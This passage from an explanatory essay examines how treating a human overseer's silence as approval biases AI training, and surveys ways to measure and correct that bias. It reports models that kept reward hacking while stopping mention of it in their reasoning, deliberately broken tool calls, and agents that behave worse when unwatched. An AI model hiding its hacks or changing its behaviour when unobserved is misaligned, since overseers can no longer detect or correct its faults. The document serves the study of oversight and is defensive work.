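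Many models reason in text before they answer, and developers read this text, or have software read it, to look for signs of *reward hacking* (getting a high score without properly doing the task). In a more recent study, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model whenever a monitor found such signs in its reasoning. With enough training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

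Google did something similar by accident in one training run, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered what the model wrote in its reasoning. During the run, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the case to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

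Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the number rose by the same 26%, to 126. The model would have left about 11 unmentioned at the start and about 46 at the end, roughly four times as many, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Someone counting suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

The run was small and played no part in any released model, and features that suggest hacking are only a rough measure of it. But Google also did a similar run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Nearly two-thirds of the hacks were still mentioned at the end of the penalised run, so the reasoning remained a useful guide to hacking, though a less reliable one than before.

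Cursor's experience with Composer is sometimes more encouraging. Jackson and colleagues argue that tricks like Composer's deliberately broken tool calls are harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation. There, a trick earns a higher score, but real users have work to finish and will object, so each attempt amounts to a bug report.

This point holds for tricks that get in the user's way, but not for an edit with a fault the user never notices, which earns the same reward as a sound one. Users could hardly overlook Composer's excessive clarifying questions, yet the company discovered even those through its own monitoring. The company also tests each new version before release, which can catch faults that users miss if the tests cover them.

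Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours at a time before returning to the user. They think feedback would then be rarer but clearer, since the user would judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. Users may well judge more accurately whether the result does what they wanted. But they would also have several hours of changes to check at once, and reviewers in He and colleagues' study approved more changes without comment as the changes piled up.

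## How can the bias be measured?

To work out how many of the engineer's silences are wrong labels, the designers need to know what share of the car's manoeuvres are bad and what share of those she catches. From her log they can get only the product of the two. If 5% of manoeuvres are bad and she catches 13.6% of those, she intervenes on 0.68% of all manoeuvres. She would intervene equally often if only 0.68% were bad and she caught every one. In the first case 4.35% of the uncorrected manoeuvres are bad, and in the second none are.

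Longer drives only measure the 0.68% more precisely. False alarms add a third unknown, because some of her interventions may have been unnecessary.

Statisticians call this an *identification problem*, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well, however much data there is. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) describes the same difficulty with medical records, which list only the diseases that a doctor has diagnosed. If few records mention a disease, it may be rare, or doctors may often miss it. Software can't determine which without an added assumption or information from outside the records.

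### Planting errors

A *planted error* is a fault that test designers insert to see whether the overseer catches it. They know where each one is, so the share she catches is a direct estimate of her detection rate.

Many airports do this with a technique called *threat image projection*. The X-ray system adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. The screener presses a button if she suspects a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it had inserted one. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests testing people who check AI decisions in a similar way, with "mystery shopping" exercises that give them deliberately misleading information.

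In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. Each screener had to see about 100 images before their score was reliable enough for comparing groups, and several hundred before it was reliable enough to justify consequences for that person.

The scores also predicted how screeners did in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. If one screener's score was a standard deviation above another's, her odds of catching a smuggled item were nearly 1.5 times as high. But screeners caught only 79% of the smuggled items, a smaller share than they caught of the planted images. Planted errors can therefore show which overseers are better, but they can also overestimate how much each overseer catches.

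One possible reason is that some planted images look fake. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners on 600 images from an airport's system. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to spot. They estimate that without this flaw, screeners at that airport would miss 12.8% of planted images instead of 11.7%. This effect is small, so unrealistic images probably explain only a little of the gap. The covert testers may also have used items or hiding places that were harder to spot.

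Planting errors also changes how hard people look. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners could expect a planted threat about once in every 35 bags, and people find a larger share of targets when targets are common. Airports want this effect, but a detection rate measured during planting will be too high to apply to a log from before planting began.

Anthropic largely avoided this by planting just one dangerous command in each tester's session, which meant that it needed a lot of testers. They caught 143 of 1,053 commands. The 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is roughly

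0.136 ± 1.96 · √(0.136 · 0.864 / 1,053)

or 11.5% to 15.7%. With only 100 testers it would have been about 7% to 20%. The interval allows for chance, but not for any difference between paid testers and programmers at work, or between the planted commands and the dangerous ones that an agent would really issue.

Planting errors is easy with permission prompts, because only the text has to change. A driving team can't safely make a real car swerve at a cyclist to see whether the engineer reacts, so it would have to use a simulator or recorded drives, where she may pay more or less attention than she would on the road.

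The measured rate also depends on which faults the designers plant. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which AI reviewers caught wrongly added items six to seven times as often as wrongly omitted ones. People may well have the same weakness, since nothing on the screen looks suspicious when a coding agent leaves out a password check. Designers should therefore measure the detection rate separately for each kind of fault. An average would hide differences that teach an agent to prefer a worse fault because it is caught less often.

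They also need to count false alarms. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out, a test that scores only the errors caught rewards suspicion. *Signal detection theory*, the standard mathematics for such tests, measures how well a person tells bad behaviour from good by

sensitivity = Φ⁻¹(d) − Φ⁻¹(f)

where d is the detection rate, f is the false alarm rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. An overseer who catches 80% of faults and stops 40% of acceptable behaviour has a sensitivity of 1.1. One who catches 50% and stops 2% has a sensitivity of 2.1, so she is the better judge. Her silence is still slightly weaker evidence of good behaviour. If 5% of behaviour is bad, 2.6% of what she lets through is bad, compared with 1.7% for the more suspicious overseer.

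*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used planted errors to test AI models that check other systems' recommendations, separating their ability to detect errors from their tendency to reject. The models were more likely to reject a recommendation, even a correct one, when they were given a more detailed account of how it was produced. In a test that contained only errors, this could have looked like better checking.

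### Auditing the silence

In a random audit, a careful second reviewer takes as much time as she needs to examine a random sample of the behaviour that drew no intervention. This measures how well the overseer catches the agent's real faults without changing how often they appear.

Suppose the car makes 10,000 manoeuvres and the engineer rightly intervenes on 68. The reviewer checks 300 of the other 9,932 and finds that 13 are bad. If the sample is typical, about 430 of the uncorrected manoeuvres are bad, and the engineer's detection rate is 68 / (68 + 430), or about 14%. Allowing for chance, the rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 21%. That range is wide, but it rules out a detection rate of 90%.

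Showing that a fault is rare takes a larger sample. If a share q of the uncorrected behaviour is bad, the chance of finding no faults in n random checks is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/q. So if the designers find no faults in n checks, they can be 95% confident that less than 3/n of the behaviour is bad, a shortcut known as the *rule of three*. They would need 300 checks without a fault to show that the share is below 1%, and 3,000 for 0.1%. Each check should cover a separate manoeuvre, because ten decisions from the same second are nearly identical.

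Companies are more likely to investigate interventions than silences, which makes the overseer look better than she is. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, illustrate it with 500 imaginary patients who have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
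|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But most patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, while only one in ten of those with normal scans did. A correction published by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes in 1983 assumes that the patients who had a biopsy are typical of everyone with the same scan result. Scaling up gives about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal ones. The scan's corrected detection rate is 67/117, or 57%.

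The correction is unstable when the audit finds few misses. If the biopsies of patients with normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected rate would have been 77%. It would have been 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected detection rate of 100%, which a single missed case would have lowered to 70%.

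The correction also assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. An audit that follows up passengers' complaints breaks this assumption. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version of the correction for several tests, which would suit a company that chooses what to audit based on both a person's verdict and the result of an automated check.

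Auditors also miss things. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of decisions, some made by people and some by language models, about which papers to include in a literature review. It could count the papers that some reviewers missed and others found, but not those that everyone missed.

### Estimating what both reviewers missed

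Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake without seeing them all. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks. If a tenth of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the lake. This method is called *capture–recapture*, and *Adapting mark-recapture methods to estimating accepted species-level diversity* gives the standard formula:

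N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches, m is the number of animals in both, and N is the total population. The same formula can estimate the total number of faults from those that two reviewers found.

Anthropic's experiment allows a rare check of the formula, because the true number of dangerous commands is known. The testers caught 143, the automated check caught 937, and both caught 137 of the same commands. The formula therefore estimates a total of 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978. Together, the testers and the automated check caught 943, which suggests they missed about 35. There were actually 1,053 dangerous commands, so they missed 110.

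The formula assumes that a command one reviewer misses is no harder for the other to catch. But the testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked and only 5.2% of those it let through, presumably because some commands were harder for both to recognise as dangerous. If the testers and the check had been independent, they would have caught about 127 of the same commands instead of 137. Those ten extra shared catches made the formula underestimate the number of commands that both had missed by two-thirds.

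Shared blind spots always push the estimate down, which makes oversight look more complete than it is. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes a similar problem in counting disease cases. Doctors who record a diagnosis in the hospital database often report it to the other databases too, so the records overlap more than they would by chance. Testing whether two sources depend on each other requires at least a third source. According to *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors per document, and the estimates were substantially too low.

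Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all miss the same things. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four AI models search company filings for financial limits set by lenders. Other models then read 220 filings in which all four had found nothing, and found such a limit in 16. All 16 misses came from rules the four models shared, such as which passages to read. Likewise, ten people who see only the prompt to run setup.py will all miss what is inside the file.

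A second source is more useful if it records something different. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture–recapture on AI agents' activity logs, using software that repeatedly lost entries. The estimate combined two logs with a record of what had changed by the end of the session. Its 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable runs, but in only 10 when the record of changes was left out. For a coding agent, the state of the user's files after a session could serve as that record.

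Even this can fail without warning. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs lost slightly more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, yet it was barely wider than before. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, explain why no statistical test can rule this out. Every such estimate needs an assumption about how the unobserved cases relate to the observed ones, and models with different assumptions can fit the data equally well but give very different totals. They advise against publishing an estimate without a good reason to believe one of the assumptions.

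### Signs of attention

Cameras and software can also record whether the overseer could have noticed a fault. They can log where she looked, how long a prompt stayed open before she approved it, or whether she opened the file she was approving.

These traces are most useful for showing that a particular silence isn't evidence of approval. The camera in Uber's car, for example, showed when the safety driver wasn't watching the road. Similarly, a user who approved setup.py without opening it can't have judged its contents.

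They are much weaker evidence that the overseer noticed what was there. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates having the right information available from detecting what matters in it. The mammogram experts, for instance, missed cancers that were on the screen in front of them. A long pause before an approval might mean that the overseer was reading carefully or had stepped away.

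Session length is another simple trace supported by some evidence. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which airport screeners' detection rate for planted images began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The rate fell by only 2% at first, then more steeply. Anthropic's testers did much worse after 50 prompts. Neither result can be used to calculate how many faults people would miss after a given number of minutes or prompts in another job.

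Designers can estimate their own users' detection rate by combining traces, such as response times, with planted errors. Suppose a company finds that users catch 5% of planted errors when they answer within two seconds and 30% when they take longer. If 60% of ordinary approvals are quick, the overall detection rate is about 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30%, or 15%. The company also learns to trust quick approvals less. It would have to repeat the test from time to time, since users who knew about the timing might wait two seconds before clicking.

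### Working back to the true fault rate

Once the designers have estimates of the detection rate d and the false alarm rate f, they can solve the problem that the log alone could not. The overseer intervenes on a share d of the bad behaviour and a share f of the rest. If p is the share that is bad, her intervention rate is

r = dp + f(1 − p)

Rearranging this gives the *Rogan–Gladen formula*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

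p = (r − f) / (d − f)

With r = 0.68%, d = 13.6% and no false alarms, p is 5%. The uncertainty in Anthropic's detection rate alone would stretch this to between 4.3% and 5.9%. False alarms matter more:

| False alarm rate | Estimated share of behaviour that is bad |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 0.2% | 3.6% |
| 0.4% | 2.1% |
| 0.6% | 0.6% |

An error of a few tenths of a percentage point in f can therefore change the conclusion completely. This is typical when interventions are rare, because even a few false alarms make up a large share of them.

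In a real example from *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026), 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimated share with HIV to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The estimate was this uncertain largely because the study that measured the test's false positives included only 32 women without HIV.

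If the intervention rate is lower than the assumed false alarm rate, the formula gives a negative result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, but they may mean that d or f is wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when an evaluator flags bad cases only slightly more often than good ones, because the denominator is then close to zero.

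In the worst case, the overseer never intervenes. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an automated quality check on an agent that takes food and drink orders. The check flagged none of 100 conversations, though human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. With d and f both at zero, the formula gives zero divided by zero. The AI model behind the check had often noted problems in its comments, but nobody had connected those comments to the part that could fail a conversation, so a log of the final verdicts would have shown no objections.

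The formula also needs rates that apply to the behaviour in question. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from examples that people have labelled, which works if those examples resemble the rest. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 prompts. With an intervention rate of 0.68% and no false alarms, the first figure implies that 4% of commands are dangerous, and the second 14%. A company would do better to apply the formula separately to early and late prompts, and to each kind of fault.

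### Comparing watched and unwatched behaviour

All these methods measure errors in the labels. To find out what the agent learned from those labels, the designers have to test the trained policy. The most direct test is to run it on the same tasks with and without signs that someone is watching, as was done on a small grid in the absent-supervisor puzzle.

For a coding agent, half of the runs could include a notice that a person will approve each command, and the other half a notice that nobody will. The software should assign the notices at random, so that the two sets of tasks are about equally difficult. It should also record every run in full, and the reviewers who look for faults shouldn't know which notice the agent received. Otherwise the comparison would pick up differences in how closely people checked.

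This kind of test needs many runs if faults are rare. Suppose the agent misbehaves in 1% of watched runs and 2% of unwatched ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the designers would need about 2,300 runs of each kind.

If the agent behaves worse when the notice says nobody is watching, its learned objective depends on oversight in a way the designers didn't intend. If its behaviour doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret. The agent may have learned to rely on another cue that the test didn't vary, such as how quickly approvals arrive. It may also misbehave equally often whether or not the notice says someone is watching. For example, a car that learned to pass too close to cyclists because the engineer rarely noticed will do it whether or not she is in her seat.

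To look for this second problem, the designers can sort the faults by how easily overseers detect them. If training has greatly reduced the faults that overseers usually catch but left the harder-to-detect ones almost as common, the agent has probably learned from what its overseers missed.

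## How can the bias be corrected?

The training software treats the overseer's silence as approval even when its designers know how often that assumption is wrong. To correct the bias, they have to change how the software interprets silence, judge the uncorrected behaviour by other evidence, or change the oversight so that less depends on silence. Most of these remedies need information that an intervention log doesn't contain.

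### Modelling the decision to step in

I-SABL worked out each trainer's habits from explicit rewards and punishments. An overseer who can only take over gives neither, so Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to take over instead. (MILE stands for "model-based intervention learning".)

They start from the fact that a person usually has to decide before seeing what the robot does next. If a robot arm is moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop, she will probably stop it, because she expects it to hit the jar. She is less likely to bother if the jar is plastic. The model turns this into four steps:

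1. The person has an action a in mind that she would take if she had control. She usually picks a good one by her own standards, but not always.
2. She has a mental model of the robot, meaning a probability for each action she thinks it might take.
3. She compares the value of her own action with the average value of what she expects from the robot, and subtracts c, the effort of stepping in.
4. The higher the result, the more likely she is to intervene.

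In symbols, the probability of an intervention in state s is

Φ(Q(s, a) − average Q of the robot's expected action − c)

where a higher Q is better and Φ is the bell-curve function that turns any number into a probability. It gives 16% for −1, 50% for 0 and 84% for 1. Economists call this a *probit* model of choice.

How strongly silence suggests that the engineer was satisfied with what she expected then depends on c. Suppose the software starts by assigning equal probability to two cases. In the first, she expects the car to do as well as she would, and in the second, she expects it to do worse by 2. If c is 1, she stays silent 84% of the time in the first case and 16% in the second, so her silence raises the probability of the first case from 50% to 84%. If c is 3, she nearly always stays silent in the first case and does so 84% of the time in the second, so her silence raises that probability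 only from 50% to 54%.

The software isn't given the values, but it doesn't need them, because the model assumes that the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of her probabilities of choosing them. That leaves two unknowns, her policy and her mental model of the robot, and MILE trains a neural network to represent each. Half of the training loss measures how well the two networks predict when she intervened, and the other half measures how well the policy network predicts what she did after taking over. The policy network then becomes the robot's policy. When she stays silent, the loss for that step is 0.11 if the model gave an intervention a probability of 10%, and 1.83 if it gave 84%. The larger loss changes the networks much more.

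Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on the simulated lunar lander and three simulated robot-arm tasks. With data from at most 15 attempts per task, it did at least as well as every rival method. But the simulated overseers used MILE's own model to decide when to intervene, which gave it an advantage. The test on a real robot arm with a real person is better evidence. The arm had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole, which its initial policy couldn't do. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each, while methods that mainly copy people barely improved.

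They also checked the model's predictions with ten volunteers, who had each first watched the robot make three attempts and so had some idea of what to expect. The volunteers took over about 30–40% of the time. The model predicted their interventions better than an ordinary neural network did, and better than always guessing that nobody would step in.

An overseer without that knowledge is a bigger problem, because the model ties her silence to what she expected the robot to do, not to what it did. An engineer who has seen the car give way at a junction forty times will expect it to do so again. If the car then fails to give way, her silence still reflects her trust in it. MILE keeps her expectations separate from the robot's behaviour, so it could in principle represent this mistake. However, Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that her expectations are accurate, and they list this assumption as a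 limitation. If she is looking at her phone, she isn't comparing the car's behaviour with her expectations at all.

MILE also estimates the chance of an intervention from the current situation alone, whereas Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to take over after progress has stalled for a while. The input for the simulated arms included the previous three time steps, but that may be too few to reveal a stall. Teegavarapu and colleagues also found evidence against the assumption that people usually pick good actions. After a typical correction, the robot needed about 3.2 times as many steps to finish as after the best available action, compared with 1.9 times for actions from ordinary demonstrations. They didn't test MILE, so it isn't clear how much these differences would harm its performance. It would be sensible to replace step 3 with a comparison of recent progress.

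Designers also have to set c for each task. In the experiments it ranged from 3 to 150, partly because the probabilities had different scales. If c is too low, the software will treat silence as stronger evidence than it is.

### Counting silence only when somebody is watching

A cruder remedy is to discard any silence from a time when the overseer wasn't watching. Suppose the engineer watches the road 70% of the time, catches 90% of bad decisions while watching and catches none otherwise. If 5% of the car's decisions are bad, about 1.9% of all its uncorrected decisions are bad, but only 0.5% of those made while she was watching. Discarding the uncorrected decisions made while she wasn't watching cuts the error rate by nearly three-quarters, but removes about 30% of the uncorrected decisions from the data.

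Discarding the data doesn't make the car safer while she looks away. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018), in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, address this by changing what a robot does when nobody is watching. Their method, attention-modified policy shaping (AMPS), learns from "good" and "bad" verdicts in the same way as the Pac-Man agent, and also from the task's reward. While the teacher is watching, the robot spends half its time trying actions she hasn't seen and the other half repeating ones she has approved. When she stops watching, it sticks to approved actions wherever it has any, so new mistakes tend to happen when she can object to them. The method never has to score her silence, because she has already explicitly approved most of what the robot does alone.

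In simulation, a robot pushed a cup to a spot at the edge of a table, with a large penalty if the cup fell off. When a programmed teacher watched 20 of 100 attempts, AMPS collected 44% more reward than the same method without the attention rule. The advantage fell to 26% when the teacher watched half the time and 6% when it watched constantly, so most of the benefit came from how AMPS handled the teacher's absence. A study with ten people and a real robot found no significant difference, though the robot made only 20 attempts per person, and each person watched 14 of them. The researchers set the periods of attention in advance, so the robot didn't have to detect them.

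A later version, *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019), lets the robot ask for attention. The robot requests feedback when no action in its current state has received more "good" verdicts than "bad" ones. It must wait for a set number of actions between requests, so that the teacher can do something else.

Twelve people copied lists of words by hand while teaching a real robot to sort four cups by colour. Each person tried three arrangements, and the robot took twelve actions in each.

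| When the teacher watched | Actions given feedback | Words copied |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever they chose (original AMPS) | 5.8 | 77 |
| At regular intervals | 4.0 | 120 |
| When the robot was unsure | 3.0 | 136 |

When the robot asked for help only if it was unsure, people copied 77.5% more words and gave 48.5% less feedback than when they decided when to watch. The robot learned about equally well in all three arrangements, but twelve actions are too few to show much. In a simulation of 100 attempts, a robot that asked when unsure needed feedback on 19 actions, compared with 185 for one that asked at regular intervals, and it collected 11% more reward.

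The robot detected attention by using an overhead camera to check for the red jacket that each participant wore. This works for detecting whether someone is standing at the table, but it would count a participant who was standing there daydreaming as attentive.

AMPS also gives the robot a reliable sign of whether anyone is watching, which is what the agents in the absent-supervisor puzzle exploited. The AMPS rule makes the robot more cautious when it is alone. But if training also rewarded the robot for avoiding objections, the same signal could teach it to take shortcuts only when the teacher is away. It would be safer to use attention records only to choose the training data, and to keep them out of the agent's input unless a fixed rule controls how the agent uses them.

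### Dividing by the detection rate

If the designers know how often the overseer catches each kind of fault, they can scale up the penalties to make up for the faults she misses. In the earlier example, harsh braking did 1 unit of harm and a close pass did 2, but their expected penalties were 0.9 and 0.4 because the engineer caught 90% of one and only 20% of the other. Dividing each penalty by its detection rate restores the right values:

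- harsh braking: 0.9 / 0.9 = 1
- close pass: 0.4 / 0.2 = 2

Each time the engineer objects to a close pass, the software multiplies the penalty by five to account for that pass and the four she missed. Survey statisticians do the same when they give extra weight to groups who rarely answer questionnaires.

No weighting can correct for a fault that nobody ever detects. If the engineer never watches the car on back roads, the expected penalty and the detection rate there are both zero, so dividing the penalty by the detection rate gives no answer.

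The method also becomes noisy when the detection rate is low. At the 13.6% that Anthropic measured, each objection gets a weight of about 7.4, so a fault with a harm of 1 receives a penalty of 7.4 about one time in seven and no penalty otherwise. The average penalty is correct, but the agent needs many examples to estimate it accurately. Estimating the harm with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 635 occurrences of the fault, compared with 11 at a detection rate of 90%. If the fault is serious, such as a coding agent deleting the wrong folder, collecting that many examples would cause a great deal of damage.

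False alarms get the same weight as correct interventions. If 500 of 10,000 decisions are bad, an overseer who detects 13.6% of the bad ones catches 68, and the weights correctly scale these up to 500. If she also stops 0.2% of the acceptable decisions, the weights scale those 19 false alarms up to about 140 faults that never happened.

Designers can cap the weights to reduce the noise, but this brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 5 and a detection rate of 13.6%, the average penalty would be 68% of the harm.

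The weights are accurate only if the detection rates used to calculate them are accurate. If the engineer catches 10% of close passes but the weights are based on a rate of 20%, the corrected penalty is 1 instead of 2, and the close pass looks no worse than harsh braking. The rate can also change during a single session. For Anthropic's testers, the correct weight would have risen from about 6 early on to about 20 after 50 prompts.

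### Treating silence as unlabelled

Software can leave uncorrected decisions unlabelled, instead of labelling them "acceptable", and estimate how likely each one is to be bad. This is called *positive-unlabelled learning*, in which some examples of one class have labels and everything else could belong to either class. Here the "positive" class is bad behaviour, and the labelled examples are those that drew an intervention. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) gives a standard method.

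The method assumes that the labelled examples are a random selection of the positive ones. For an overseer, this means that she is equally likely to catch every bad decision, whatever kind it is. Under this assumption, Elkan and Noto show that the chance of a label differs from the chance of being positive by a constant factor. If g(x) is the predicted chance of an intervention in situation x and d is the detection rate, then

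P(bad | x) = g(x) / d

The designers first train a model to predict interventions, as if silence meant "acceptable", and then correct its predictions. Suppose it gives a 3% chance of an intervention when the car approaches a wet junction at a certain speed, and the engineer catches 20% of bad decisions. The chance that the approach is bad is then 15%. If she stays silent, it falls to

(1 − d)/d × g(x)/(1 − g(x)) = 4 × 0.03/0.97

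or about 12%. The software can then train on that silent approach as 12% bad and 88% acceptable, instead of treating it as entirely acceptable.

Elkan and Noto can estimate d from the log by averaging g(x) over corrected examples that they kept out of training. This works only under the further assumption that the recorded situation determines whether the behaviour was bad. Every silence in a situation like the corrected ones is then a missed fault, so the frequency of interventions in those situations equals the detection rate. Without that assumption, the log can't separate the fault rate from the detection rate. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* calls both assumptions "very strong".

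The random-selection assumption fails when overseers catch some faults more easily than others. Suppose the log covers 100 cases of harsh braking and 100 close passes, all of them bad, and the engineer catches 90 of the first and 20 of the second. Averaging the predicted chance of correction over the 110 corrected cases gives a detection rate of 77%, because most of these cases are harsh braking. The formula then puts the chance that a close pass is bad at 0.20 / 0.77, or 26%, although all of them were bad. For harsh braking it gives 116%, which is impossible, so the designers can at least tell that something is wrong.

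Selective monitoring is the extreme case. If the engineer never watches the car on back roads, she never intervenes there, so the model learns that g(x) is zero and rates the car's driving there as certainly acceptable. The result is the same as if her silence had been labelled as approval.

A weaker assumption is that the chance of a bad decision being labelled depends only on certain recorded features. An engineer might catch 90% of bad decisions in daylight and 50% at night, but catch them at random within each group. Bekker and colleagues build the labelling process into the training loss, so that every example can have its own detection rate, d. Each intervention counts as 1/d bad decisions, and the software subtracts the extra 1/d − 1 from the "acceptable" total.

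This method corrects the labels in the earlier example of a corner that the car always takes too fast. Over 100 passes, the engineer intervened 40 times, leaving 60 passes labelled acceptable. With a detection rate of 40%, each intervention counts as 2.5 bad passes and cancels 1.5 acceptable ones, which gives the correct totals of 100 bad passes and no acceptable ones. The weights make the method as noisy as dividing penalties by the detection rate, and it can't correct the bias where that rate is zero.

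Positive-unlabelled learning also assumes that every label is correct. A safety driver who takes over to let another car past has not found a fault, so the designers need to remove such cases before training.

### Scoring what the robot did alone

All these methods still depend on the overseer having objected to something. RIFT also uses information from an earlier policy, and RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, also uses whether each attempt at a task succeeded. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, which trains a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

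The robot makes many attempts at a task. An expert watches some of them and takes over to correct serious mistakes, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. Training then has three main steps:

1. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain before the robot finishes the task. Failed attempts get a very low value.
2. The software uses these predictions to score each action by its *advantage*, here meaning how much more progress the robot made over the next 50 steps than expected.
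3. The robot's policy trains on all the data, with each action marked "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold and "negative" otherwise. When the robot later does the task, it gets the "positive" mark as part of its instruction.

Suppose the value function predicts that 400 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 330. The robot has made 70 steps of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is +20. If the second prediction is 380, the advantage is −30, and the robot was probably fumbling. A gripper that hovers beside a can for 50 steps would score badly even if the overseer never intervened.

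Amin and colleagues generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they counted only about 10% as positive. Software that treated silence as approval would have counted every uncorrected step as positive.

The method worked well on long, fiddly tasks. Training on the robot's own attempts and the experts' corrections more than doubled the number of tasks it completed per hour when making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of at most 300 attempts per robot raised the number completed per hour by 50% without any corrections. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up, starting from a position that often led it to get this wrong. After two rounds of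 600 attempts, again without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. Training can therefore remove a fault that nobody stepped in to correct, as long as somebody marks the result as a failure.

The experiments didn't include a version that treated silence as approval, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from scoring the silent stretches. Two other ways of training on the same data and advantage scores did much worse, so how the policy uses the scores also matters. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP for humanoid robots in shops, again with an operator who steps in only when necessary.

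People still have to judge every attempt, which takes much less work than judging every action but more than saying nothing. Their judgements also limit which faults the method can find. If the engineer's car were scored on whether it arrived and how long it took, squeezing past a cyclist would earn a positive mark for saving time. To prevent this, the designers would have to count close passes as failures, which requires somebody or something to detect them.

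RECAP also marks every correction as positive, regardless of the value function's estimate. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always give good corrections, but they acknowledge that experts can't guarantee consistent quality. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, nearly a third of takeovers left the robot further from its goal, which suggests that designers should check this assumption before adopting it.

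### Asking instead of waiting

The designers can also make training depend less on silence by asking the overseer for explicit judgements at random moments. Unlike waiting for her to object, this gives every kind of behaviour a known chance of review, so the software can weight her answers correctly without estimating how often she looks at back roads.

In the audit of the car's 9,932 uncorrected manoeuvres, a careful reviewer checked 300 at random and found 13 bad ones. Because the reviewer checked about one manoeuvre in 33, each bad one can count about 33 times in training. Although few, these examples show faults that the engineer missed and that are therefore absent from her 68 interventions. The reviewer can also mark the other 287 as acceptable, so that training can use actual approval of those manoeuvres instead of inferring it from silence.

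A random sample of 300 manoeuvres will probably miss a fault that happens once in 10,000. To catch rare faults, designers can sample risky situations more heavily, for example by checking every tenth pass of a cyclist but only every thousandth stretch of empty road, as long as they record the sampling rates and weight the answers accordingly.

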